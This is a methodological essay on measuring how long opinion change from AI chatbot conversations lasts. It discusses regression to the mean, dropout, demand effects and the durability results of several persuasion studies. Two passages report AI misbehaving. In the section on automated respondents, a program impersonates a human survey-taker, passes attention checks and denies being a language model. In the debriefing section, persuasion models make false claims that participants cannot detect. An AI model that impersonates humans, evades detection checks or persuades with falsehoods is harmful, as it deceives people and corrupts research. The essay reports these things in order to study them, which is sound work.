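In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) asked whether people who change their answer keep the new one. They compared two models. Under "active updating", a person adjusts their last answer in response to new experience, so a change carries into later answers. Under "settled dispositions", each person has a fixed baseline and departs from it temporarily.

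With two waves the models are indistinguishable, because a move from 40 to 53 fits both. At a third wave, the updating model predicts another answer near 53, while the settled model predicts one near 46.5, the average of the two. The researchers combined the models in one equation:

predicted third answer = a + b × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

Here b measures how predictable the answers are overall, and φ is the weight on the more recent of the two earlier answers. If φ is .5, both are equally informative and there is no sign of updating. As updating becomes more common, φ rises towards 1.

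They fitted this equation to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, using panels whose members each answered three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. For 75 of the questions, they found no reason to prefer any other value of φ to .5. Most of the estimates lay between .5 and .6. They concluded that most apparent change was short-lived or measurement error.

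One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves. If none of those changes had been lasting, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again at the third wave, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, under 1 per cent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. That count is probably somewhat low, since some of the 129 would also have made a lasting change. If everyone who made a lasting change kept the new answer and the others split evenly, about 37 people, or 1.6 per cent of the sample, made one.

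Some questions did show updating, including all six about gay rights, in years when leading politicians were changing their positions. Party affiliation and churchgoing, which other people and institutions help to sustain, also showed updating. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest φ, but the president had changed between waves, so people were judging a different person.

Measurement error pulls φ towards .5, so the test can miss real updating. The panels' two-year gaps could also hide a change that lasted six months. The constant a absorbs any shift that everyone shares, so a chatbot could permanently raise every participant's opinion by five points and leave φ at .5. The test detects lasting change only when some people move more than others, so researchers still need a control group to find the average effect.

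Adults may also change more than this. According to *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six long-running panels, the short panels' finding conflicts with growing evidence of change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* reports that sociologists generally agree that people sometimes shift substantially, but that persistent change in adulthood is rare for most attitudes. Ten minutes with a chatbot is a small event compared with having a child or losing a job. A claim that it permanently converted a large share of people therefore needs strong evidence, though surveys of ordinary life cannot rule it out.

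### What random assignment fixes

Random error makes the estimate of a treatment effect less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the errors average out equally in the two groups. Some of Ruth's neighbours will answer too high and others too low, whether they talked about the charge or about holidays. Converse's guessers don't bias the estimate either, but averaging over people who have no opinion may hide a larger effect on those who have one.

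This protection applies only to effects measured in points. To compare studies, many researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation of the ratings, and noise in the ratings makes this standardised effect smaller. With a reliability of .75, the standardised effect is √.75, or about 87 per cent, of what error-free ratings would give.

Noise is a bigger problem for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose that 30 per cent of the control group and 50 per cent of the treated group support the charge, but one in ten supporters and one in ten opponents give the wrong answer. The observed shares will be 34 and 50 per cent, so an effect of 20 percentage points shrinks to 16. The errors don't cancel in the control group because opponents outnumber supporters, so more people wrongly answer yes than wrongly answer no.

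Random assignment also cannot identify which people changed. If the ratings have a reliability of .75, Ruth's would have to move by about 35 points for the change to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5 per cent level. Even then, something other than the chatbot might have caused it.

### Counting converts

Reports of persuasion experiments still often include such counts because "half of them changed their minds" is easier to grasp than an average. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among participants who initially opposed the stance they were assigned, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the type of persuader.

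The conversion of 48 per cent of opponents cannot all be attributed to AI, because the count starts from people with low baseline ratings. Regression to the mean will raise their average next time even if nobody argues with them, just as it lowered the ratings of high-scoring control participants in the study of chatbots and moral values. If ratings average 50 and correlate at .75 between two occasions, someone who starts at 20 should next answer about 50 + .75 × (20 − 50), or 27.5.

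Some opponents will cross the midpoint even if the average rating doesn't change. If ratings follow a bell curve centred on 50, and r is the correlation between the first and second rating, the share of initial opponents who later appear as supporters is arccos(r)/π, with the angle in radians. That share is 11 per cent at the correlation of .94 from *The AI's Poker Face*, 23 per cent at .75, and a third at .50, a plausible correlation for a single question repeated months later. The same count of "converts" is therefore weaker evidence of persuasion at a later wave than on the day of the conversation.

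The control group would show what share of opponents changed sides without persuasion. Subtracting that share from the 48 per cent would give the net share that AI converted. Hackenburg and colleagues don't report the control group's share in their main text, which refers readers to an appendix for details of the analysis. Their comparison of AI with human persuaders is more reliable, because random assignment exposes both groups of opponents to the same regression to the mean. The difference of 16.5 percentage points (interval 12.9 to 20.1) is therefore good evidence that AI converted more opponents than human persuaders did.

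The share of opponents who become supporters also depends on how many start just below the midpoint, so it can be large without any dramatic change of opinion. If everyone's opinion rises by 13 points on the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of .94, about 40 per cent of initial opponents now count as supporters. They include people who went from 49 to 62, but not people who went from 10 to 23.

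A small experiment shows how much a comparison group can shrink an apparent effect. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports on 83 people who discussed a topic with a chatbot, and counts opinion shifts from the conversation logs. Opinions changed for 59 per cent of people whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 31 per cent of those whose chatbot was balanced, and 33 per cent of those whose chatbot agreed. Disagreement added 28 percentage points relative to the balanced chatbot, with a rough 95 per cent interval of 3 to 53. The 31 per cent isn't pure noise, because a balanced discussion can also change minds, so a chat about an unrelated subject would have been a cleaner comparison.

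Researchers who want to report conversions can reduce the effect of regression to the mean by taking two baseline ratings some weeks apart. They use the first to decide who counts as an opponent and measure change from the second, by which time most of the regression has happened. They still need the share of opponents in the control group who have crossed the midpoint at every later wave, because some people near it will keep crossing in both directions.

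## Dropout, repeated questioning and answers given to please

Random error makes the comparison between treated people and controls less precise but favours neither group. Other problems bias the result in one direction, and a larger sample doesn't remove them. People may leave the panel because of their conversation with the AI, remember their earlier answers, or say what they think the researchers hope to hear, and some participants may be bots.

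### Dropout

Ruth's neighbour Colin also talks to the chatbot about the traffic charge. He finds it pushy, keeps his rating at 20 and ignores the invitation to the follow-up survey three months later. Had he been assigned to chat about holidays, he would have come back and answered 20 again. His absence raises the treated group's average without changing the control group's, so the study overstates the lasting effect. Dropout can also make a study understate it, for example if people the chatbot convinced regard the matter as settled and skip the follow-up.

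Dropout unrelated to the conversation does less harm. If busy parents leave both groups at the same rate, the comparison among those who stay is still fair, though the result may not apply to busy parents.

Some people drop out before giving their first re-rating. A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, asked about people who quit during the chat, because those willing to continue might also be more open to persuasion by a language model. In their experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5 and 5 per cent of participants at this stage. In two of the four studies, dropout differed between conditions and was lower among people whose partner was an AI. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds per reply and the AI took less than one, so some people may have left because they were tired of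 waiting.

To detect the problem, researchers compare the two groups' return rates, then the baselines and immediate ratings of the people who returned. If the returning treated people had an average baseline of 44 and the returning controls 40, the groups are no longer alike. Matching baselines are only weak evidence that the groups are still alike, because someone with Colin's baseline but a milder temper may have stayed when he left. The best remedy is to lose fewer people, by paying participants properly for the later waves and sending both groups the same reminders.

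Reweighting adjusts for uneven dropout after the data are collected by giving more weight to people who return when most people like them didn't. Suppose half the residents opposed the charge at baseline and half supported it. In the treated group, 40 per cent of the opponents return and average 30, while 80 per cent of the supporters return and average 70. The plain average is 56.7, because supporters now outnumber opponents two to one. Weighting each opponent by 1/0.4 and each supporter by 1/0.8 restores the even split and lowers the average to 50. If the control group lost equal shares of both and averages 48, the estimated effect falls from 8.7 points to two.

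Analysts estimate each person's chance of returning from many characteristics. These can include the immediate rating and how much the person enjoyed the chat, provided the analysts estimate the chances separately for each group. The method assumes that, among people who look alike on everything recorded, those who left would have answered like those who stayed. If Colin left for a reason that nobody measured, weighting cannot correct for his absence.

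### Lee bounds

Researchers who doubt that assumption can calculate how large the bias could be. Suppose 66 per cent of controls and 60 per cent of treated people return. The crudest method gives every missing person an extreme answer, first 0 for the treated and 100 for the controls, then the reverse. The two resulting estimates are 74 points apart, too wide a range to be useful.

The economist David Lee proposed much narrower bounds, based on one assumption about why the return rates differ. Here the assumption is that the persuasive conversation drove some people away and brought back nobody who would have stayed away after a neutral one. Then out of every 66 controls who returned, 60 would have returned in either group, and the other six are people whom the chatbot would have driven off. A fair comparison leaves those six out. Nobody knows which six they are, so the analyst tries both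 extremes:

1. Remove the 9 per cent of returning controls with the highest ratings (6/66) and compare the rest with the treated group.
2. Put them back, remove the 9 per cent with the lowest ratings, and compare again.

If ratings follow a bell curve, cutting off a share p at one end moves the average by σ × φ(z)/(1 − p), where σ is the standard deviation, z is the cut-off's distance from the average in standard deviations, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. With p = 0.091, z is 1.34 and φ(z)/(1 − p) is 0.18. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the control average moves up or down by 4.5 points, depending on which end is cut. If the observed effect at three months is four points, the true effect could be anywhere from −0.5 to 8.5 points, before allowing for sampling error.

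Analysts can narrow the range by trimming within groups of people with similar baseline ratings. If the baseline rating correlates at 0.8 with the later rating, the standard deviation within those groups is 15 points. The table assumes that the gap in return rates is the same at every baseline rating.

| Treated people who return, against 66% of controls | Controls trimmed | Shift in the control average, no baseline used | Shift after trimming within baselines |
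|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.5% | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 63% | 4.5% | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 60% | 9.1% | 4.5 points | 2.7 points |

When the treatment and control groups return at equal rates, the upper and lower bounds on the effect are the same. This single estimate is valid only if the chatbot affects dropout in one direction. If it annoys some participants into leaving and encourages others to stay, the return rates can be equal even though different kinds of people return in each group.

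Hackenburg and colleagues used both reweighting and bounding in their follow-up, which about 69 per cent of the participants in the three opinion studies answered. Return rates did not differ between people who had talked to AI and people who had talked to humans, and AI's advantage remained after both checks, which supports the 1.5-point advantage over human persuaders. The main text reports no such check for the 1.9-point effect of AI against a neutral chat. On the assumptions in the table's last column, trimming 6 per cent of the controls would bring that effect's lower bound to zero. This would happen if 65 per cent of people returned after the persuasive chats and 69 per cent after the neutral ones.

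Their design gives some protection against this. Participants averaged about four conversations each, on different issues, and the software assigned a partner separately for each one. When a person never comes back, the data lose all of that person's conversations, often neutral ones along with persuasive ones. A single irritating chat therefore unbalances the groups less than it would in a panel where each person has only one conversation.

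### Repeated questioning

Taking part in a panel can itself change people, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. After two waves of questions about the charge, Ruth notices headlines about it that she would once have skipped. This need not bias the treatment effect, because the control group answers the same questions on the same dates, but it can if the questions affect the two groups differently.

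The baseline question could bias the measured effect in either direction. Ruth has just entered 40 and may not want to look fickle ten minutes later, which would shrink the effect. Or she may realise that the researchers plan to measure a change and report one to please them, which would inflate it. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston compared designs with and without repeated measures in 2021 and concluded that researchers could largely dismiss these worries. But *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. By January 2025, 88 papers had cited the 2021 study solely to justify asking the same question twice.

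Researchers can test whether asking the baseline question changes the treatment effect by leaving that question out for a random subset of people. This makes four groups, persuasion and control, each with and without a baseline, and the researchers compare the treatment effect with and without the baseline question. The test needs a large sample. With 880 people in each group, a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.8 between baseline and later answers, it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a distortion of about four points, and it will usually miss a two-point distortion.

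When measuring lasting change, remembering the immediate re-rating matters more than remembering the baseline. Ruth answered 53 straight after the chat. If she remembers that number in the summer and repeats it, her answer will show an effect that may have faded. Control participants who repeat their earlier answers are not repeating a rating raised by the chat, so memory inflates both the later treatment effect and the retention ratio.

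Researchers can skip the immediate re-rating for a random third of each group. If the effect at three months is the same among people who never gave an immediate answer, repetition isn't producing it. Researchers can still calculate a retention ratio for these people, because random assignment lets them use the immediate effect measured in everyone else. Druckman and Leeper took a similar precaution in a panel on political framing. They asked one key question only in the final survey, so that participants would not feel pressed to keep their opinions stable, according to Mummolo and Peterson's *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2018).

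To avoid another kind of conditioning, Hackenburg and colleagues never asked participants whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI, because the question might have affected the next conversation. They also report that AI's advantage held in people's first session, before anyone had learned the routine.

### Demand effects

Participants who guess what the researchers hope to find may change their answers to match. The guess is easy in a persuasion study, where a participant might answer a question, spend ten minutes in an argument about it, and then see the same question again. Participants who answer to please make the effect look larger than it is, while contrary participants who refuse to change their answers make it look smaller.

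Mummolo and Peterson tested how much respondents answer to please researchers by telling them the hypothesis. They ran five online surveys with more than 12,000 respondents, repeating five well-known experiments. In one, people chose between news items from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC, which tested whether they preferred sources friendly to their own party. The researchers randomly gave people no information about the study's purpose, a hint, or an explicit statement of it. In a second survey, they told some people that the researchers expected a preference for friendly outlets and others that they expected the opposite. If people answer to please, the preference should grow in the first group and shrink in the second.

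In these experiments, knowing the hypothesis did not make people confirm it. In three further surveys, the researchers offered some respondents a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the stated hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased one treatment effect by 14 percentage points and another by five, though the second increase was only marginally significant. The bonus made no detectable difference in the samples bought from the survey company Qualtrics.

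One objection is that the respondents weren't paying attention. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, a 2019 blog post, attributes to Sood the view that this explains the whole result. The surveys offer him some support. Stating the hypothesis outright in the first survey raised the share who could later pick it from a list by only 14 to 19 percentage points. If all of those extra people had moved their answers by ten points to please the researchers, the average effect would have grown by less than two points, which is easy to miss. Mummolo and Peterson agree that inattention is common and treat it as one reason why demand effects are rare. Their argument is reasonable for a survey people click through, but less reassuring for a 14-minute conversation in which participants write replies, and from which Hackenburg and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an engagement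 check.

Mummolo and Peterson also estimated how much a wish to please could inflate treatment effects in a bad case. People who had correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment unaided showed a treatment effect in the next that was six points larger, on a 0–100 scale, than that of people who had not, though the difference could easily be chance. If it were real and entirely due to a wish to please, it would inflate an average effect by two or three points. When they subtracted three points from 40 treatment effects in an earlier set of experiments, only two lost statistical significance. They concluded that the problem matters only for very small effects. The persuasion effects that remain after several months are often that small.

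de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, took the opposite approach and provoked demand effects on purpose. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, they told some participants that they expected them to give, work or invest more than they normally would, and told others to expect less. Provided that ordinary hints in a study are weaker than these instructions, the uninfluenced answer lies between the two groups' averages. The gap averaged 0.13 standard deviations. A stronger version, in which participants would "do us a favor" by doing more or less, opened a gap of 0.6.

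On ratings with a standard deviation of 25 points, those gaps would be about three and 15 points. The second is larger than the 12.9 points by which AI moved opinions on the day in the expert-persuader experiments, so people can shift that far when somebody asks them to. It is hard to say whether a polite chatbot amounts to asking. Many of the tasks also involved real money, whereas people lose no money by moving a slider. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of the field by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), finds that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough. Persuasion researchers could check this themselves by adding the weak instructions to a follow-up, in both directions and in both groups, and reporting how much the effect changes.

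### Could a wish to please last for months?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects which persist for months are hard to reconcile with people saying what they thought the researchers wanted. This is a good argument against simple politeness as the explanation. A participant may feel she owes something to a conversation partner who has just spent ten minutes on her, but that feeling has surely gone ten months later. To please the researchers, she would also have to remember which side the chatbot took.

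The argument is weaker against the possibility that participants wanted to look consistent. The follow-up repeated the original questions and came from the same researchers who had paid the participants before. Participants who remembered coming to support a policy might well have expected the researchers to compare their two answers.

AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a small number of such people could account for what remained. If one treated person in seven repeated their first-day answer, and everyone else went back completely to what they would have said without treatment, the remaining effect would be about 1.8 points. With the same fraction, the human persuaders' remaining effect would be one point, well inside their interval of −1.1 to 1.9, so the fading of the human effect does not rule out this explanation.

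Few participants could recall three slider positions from months earlier, perhaps on each of four issues, but a vague memory of having ended up in favour would be enough to keep their answers consistent. That memory doesn't necessarily bias the results. A participant who remembers being convinced and still agrees has been persuaded in the ordinary sense. Her answer is biased only if she would answer differently when nobody could compare it with her earlier ones.

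The argument also applies only to the opinion change that lasted, so it leaves open how much of the 11 points that disappeared was real persuasion that faded and how much came from participants answering to please from the start.

A disguised follow-up would test the consistency explanation directly. A different research team, with its own name and page design, invites the same people to a general survey on local affairs. One of its 30 questions is about the traffic charge, and nothing mentions a chatbot. If the researchers send the disguised survey to a random half of the panel and the open one to the rest, the difference between the two treatment effects estimates how much the familiar setting contributes to the measured effect. The question about the charge should be worded identically in both surveys, so that differences in wording don't affect the comparison.

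Political scientists who study canvassing can more easily hide the link between the persuasion and the follow-up survey, because a survey can seem unrelated to a stranger who knocked at the door. In most AI experiments the conversation takes place inside the survey, so participants can easily connect the two. Linking a second survey to the first also requires consent. Researchers can truthfully ask at the start for permission to combine a person's answers across studies on various subjects, without revealing the purpose. Mummolo and Peterson doubt that disguises are worth the effort and the deception in ordinary survey experiments, but the case for them is stronger when the effect is two points.

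### Debriefing

If researchers debrief participants right after the first session, the three-month effect measures the persuasion that remains after people learn that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. People outside a study get no such warning, so the figure may underestimate what a campaign's chatbot would achieve. A debrief can also inflate the figure by telling participants what result the researchers expect before they answer again.

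Waiting until the last wave avoids this but leaves people misinformed in the meantime, and someone who believes a false claim about a vaccine for ten months may act on it. This is a real problem with current systems. In the expert-persuader experiments, unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and some models were much less accurate than the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could hardly tell, since the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

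A study with no later waves avoids the trade-off. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the researchers debriefed everyone after measuring the outcomes, so participants who signed a real petition under their own names got the explanation only afterwards. The one-month effect in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* is what remained after an immediate debrief.

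Researchers could compromise by correcting false statements immediately and explaining the study's purpose at the end. Corrections will also weaken the effect, but only the part that depended on falsehoods, which researchers have no good reason to preserve. Where delay does little harm, they could instead debrief a random half of each group immediately and the rest after the final wave. This would show how much of the opinion change a debrief reverses, which would help in interpreting every panel that used one. An ethics board may reasonably allow the delay in a study about parking charges but refuse it in one about vaccines.

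### Automated respondents

A panel study relies on the same human answering each survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes surveys by itself, using OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words. It takes on an invented age, income and home state, pauses as if reading, and types its answers key by key with occasional typos. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks. When told to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time.

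Such respondents would dilute the effect measured in a persuasion study if they answered alike in both groups. Westwood's program could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data to confirm it, an automated demand effect. The program keeps a record of its earlier answers to stay coherent, and this is the greatest danger for a panel, because a program that carried the record from one wave to the next would show perfect retention. Disabling copy and paste, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, would not stop a program that types its answers.

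Westwood showed that this is possible and says there is no precise measure of how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that he treated three things as one. A person may use a chatbot to help with an answer, a person may hand a survey link to a program, or a program may hold an account in a survey company's panel with no human behind it. Westwood tested the second. The third requires an account with a credible history that passes the company's checks on devices and behaviour over time, and a program would need something close to that to stay in a multi-wave study. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, and two of the reply's five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, which supplied the participants for the expert-persuader experiments.

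Prolific also funded the most direct evidence on how common AI responses are. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In an earlier test, the detection tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by known AI systems and none of those completed by 124 people. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outsiders examine the tool. The test also provides little evidence on whether the tool can detect programs built to evade it. The flagged answers were mostly poor, whereas AI systems tested on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure, so the study's lead author suspects that the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripts.

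The difference between those two rates matters a great deal for long-run effects. Suppose programs shifted by 12.9 points on the day and kept the whole shift, while every human reverted completely. If programs made up 1 per cent of the sample, the measured lasting effect would be 0.1 points. At 16 per cent, it would be 2.1 points, more than the whole effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

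Dishonest humans may be a more common problem than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Litman's discovery that many apparent bots were people abroad who knew little English and answered surveys for money, and that some people traded Mechanical Turk worker identities on Facebook. If someone sells an account between waves, the buyer answers the later surveys without having had the conversation, which makes the lasting effect look smaller than it is. Researchers can catch some of these cases by asking for the year of birth at every wave.

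## How long opinion change caused by AI conversations has lasted

Researchers have resurveyed people between two weeks and ten months after a short AI conversation. Some found that the whole effect on opinion remained, while one team found that about a seventh of it did. The length of the wait doesn't fully explain the difference, because one effect held for two months while another shrank by more than half in one month.

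### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

Most later work starts from *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. In the study, 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against that theory over three rounds of messages, while control participants discussed a neutral subject with it. The persuasive conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20 per cent on average, so someone who began at 80 on a 0–100 scale would typically end near 64. The reduction had not shrunk two months later.

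In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues have since used conversations tailored to people's beliefs to reduce election denial. The claim that opinion change can last two months still rests mainly on the original experiment. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier follow-ups of conversational AI and cited only two, the original experiment and a one-month follow-up.

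### Political opinions after one month

The first study in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* surveyed UK adults again one month after GPT-4o had argued with them about policy. In conversations on ten issues taken from opinion polls, 36 per cent of the immediate effect remained, and in a second set covering several hundred issues, 42 per cent remained. Both lasting effects were clearly different from zero (p < .001). Hackenburg and colleagues also found that talking to GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41 per cent, more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. These figures imply an immediate effect of about ten points, of which about four lasted. The percentage of participants who returned for the follow-up is reported in a supplement, not in the main text.

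*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election in which a chatbot argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in three rounds of messages with about 2,300 people. There was no neutral group, so the treatment effect is the gap between people who heard the case for Harris and people who heard the case for Trump, which was about 2.4 points on a scale running from one candidate to the other. More than a month later, 84 per cent of participants returned for a follow-up, and the researchers concluded that slightly more than a third of the effect had persisted.

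*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, cites that third in answer to critics who suspected that the first shifts were volatile. But the figure is a regression slope, not the usual kind of retention ratio. Lin and colleagues used how far each person moved during the conversation to predict how far that person was from their baseline a month later. The slope was 0.34 (interval 0.23 to 0.44), so someone who had moved ten points further than another person during the conversation was, on average, 3.4 points further along at the follow-up.

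A slope of that size can appear when the chatbot has persuaded nobody. Suppose Ruth's opinion never changes, and her three answers are three imperfect readings of it. If she happens to answer too low at baseline, she will probably answer higher straight after the chat and higher again a month later, so her two changes go together. Let s be the correlation between the two answers on the first day, and r the correlation of either one with the answer a month later. If answers are equally spread on all three occasions, the slope after adjusting for the baseline is

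slope = r / (1 + s).

The slope is 0.39 when s = .94, the same-session correlation from *The AI's Poker Face*, and r = .75. Steadier answers increase the slope, up to a limit of one half.

Lin and colleagues preferred the slope because it has more statistical power. In their simulations it detected persistence in 85 per cent of the scenarios, against 41 per cent for a direct comparison of the two groups. But the simulated people answered the baseline question without error, and the treatment caused all of their immediate change, so the simulations could not show how baseline error affects the slope. The researchers accept that the method is correlational, but argue that an outside influence is unlikely to have mattered because only about eight minutes separated the first two answers. However, random error in the baseline answer can distort the slope no matter how short that interval is.

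They also compared the randomly assigned groups directly. On that measure, 26 per cent of the effect on candidate preference remained, or roughly 0.6 points, and it was not significantly different from zero. The results for voting intentions show how far the two methods can diverge:

| Outcome | Slope | Effect on the day | Effect over a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would vote for Harris | 0.50 | 3.1 percentage points | 3.0 (interval 0.4 to 5.5) |
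| Would vote for Trump | 0.63 | 2.2 percentage points | 0.04 (−2.6 to 2.6) |

The outcome with the higher slope had no detectable effect left. The intervals are wide, so the difference between the candidates could be due to chance, but the ranking is the opposite of what the slopes suggested. The study found that about a quarter of the effect on candidate preference remained, but it was too small to rule out that none did.

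The same researchers ran experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, where the immediate effects were two to four times as large. In Canada, chatbots arguing for Mark Carney increased the share of people intending to vote for him by 8.4 percentage points, and those arguing for Pierre Poilievre increased his share by 9.8. In Poland, the increases were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. The supplement describes a follow-up only for the United States, so the one-third figure should not be applied to Canada or Poland. The larger initial effects may come from voters who hold their opinions loosely, and those voters might also change back sooner.

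Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports that a chatbot encouraging moderate positions reduced polarisation among Americans discussing support for Ukraine, and that the effect persisted for a month. The reduction was about 20 percentage points in an experiment with 811 people, compared with a group whose chatbot confirmed what they already thought. If that agreement made the comparison group more extreme, it caused part of the 20-point difference and part of whatever remained a month later, but the experiment had no neutral chat to separate the two effects.

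### Moral judgements after two weeks

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports an effect that grew over time, which is unusual. Its 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, each rated eight mild wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four of them with a chatbot built on ByteDance's Doubao model, which tried to make them stricter or more lenient. After rating the other four, they talked about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Each conversation lasted five minutes. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated the same wrongs again.

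Subtracting the change in the control ratings removes most of the growth. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, ratings of immorality fell by 0.50 of a step on the nine-point scale that day and by 0.67 at the follow-up, while the control ratings fell by 0.03 and then by 0.20. The difference is 0.47 of a step both times, or 5.9 points on a 0–100 scale. Where the chatbot argued for strictness, the effect increased somewhat, from about 1.25 steps to 1.5, but this estimate is based on only 26 people, and the ratings on the two later occasions did not differ significantly.

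The study also combines both directions in an index of proportional change. After the researchers removed two outliers, the gap between the persuasive and neutral conversations was 0.107 on the day of the conversation and 0.128 two weeks later. The later gap only just reached significance (p = .043), so it might depend on removing those two people.

The effect is therefore better described as fully retained than as growing, and even that may overstate how much of it lasted. The chatbot argued for lowering ratings above 5 and raising ratings below 5, and regression to the mean would move them in the same directions. In the control average, which combines high and low starters, this drift largely cancels out. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports extra analyses intended to rule out regression to the mean, but they do not fit well with the drop already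 noted among control ratings that started high. The chatbot's small effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved had disappeared after two weeks.

### Policy opinions after five to ten months

The expert-persuader experiments of 2026 have the longest follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues used six models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and told them to persuade by providing information. The median time to follow-up was ten months for the first two studies and five months for the third. The follow-up effects reported earlier, 1.9 points for AI and 0.4 for human persuaders, combine all three studies. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up (published a plan for it in advance), but they reused the preregistered statistical models.

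The table below shows the results side by side. For studies that used another scale, it gives an approximate equivalent in points if there is one.

| Study | Model | Topic | Returned | Wait | Effect on the day | Later effect | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | GPT-4 Turbo | Participant's own conspiracy theory | – | 2 months | Belief down 20% | Belief down 20% | About 100% |
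| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | UK policy | – | 1 month | About 10 points | About 4 points | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-4o and others, with web search | Harris or Trump | 84% of about 2,300 | Over 1 month | About 2.4 points | About 0.6 points, not significant | 26% |
| Walter | – | US support for Ukraine | – | 1 month | Polarisation down 20 percentage points | Persisted | – |
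| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Doubao 1.5 Pro | Moral judgements (leniency) | 89% of 53 | 2 weeks | 5.9 points | 5.9 points | About 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: AI | Six models | UK policy | 69% of 4,055 (all groups) | 5–10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| The same study: human persuaders | None | UK policy | As above | 5–10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not significant | 5% |

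The Waterloo thesis on kidney markets is too imprecise to add a useful row.

### How long human persuasion lasts

Persuasion by people also fades at very different speeds. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported on 56 canvassers who talked with Miami voters at their doors for about ten minutes and asked them to remember a time when others had judged them for being different. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The experiment involved 501 voters, far fewer than the AI studies, but it used the kind of control visit and disguised follow-up survey described earlier.

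The professional canvassers in the 2026 study had a less lasting effect than the Miami canvassers, but their methods differed. They typed messages to strangers about an assigned policy, whereas the Miami canvassers stood on people's doorsteps and drew out their own experiences. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that listening produces more durable change. Hackenburg and colleagues included a version of the Miami method among the eight strategies they gave to AI in 2025. It was less persuasive immediately afterward than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, but they did not report whether its effect lasted longer than the others. A strategy that ranks low after ten minutes could rank high after three months, and researchers who choose prompts by their immediate effect would not discover this.

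The effects of political advertisements generally fade faster. In *How Quickly We Forget* (2013), Seth Hill, James Lo, Lynn Vavreck and John Zaller compared the timing of advertisements with voters' preferences. Most of the effect decayed quickly, but in the 2000 presidential campaign some of it lasted at least six weeks. In state and local races, the effects were larger at first and disappeared more completely. The researchers did not randomly assign the advertisements or follow the same voters over time, so their decay estimates depend on whether they accounted for everything else that changed during a campaign.

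In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned panel participants to read one of five newspaper opinion pieces or none. The articles at first moved opinions by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or eight points out of 100, and some effect remained after a month. Ordinary prose that readers cannot reply to can therefore change opinions about as much as some chatbots do, and the change can persist to a similar degree.

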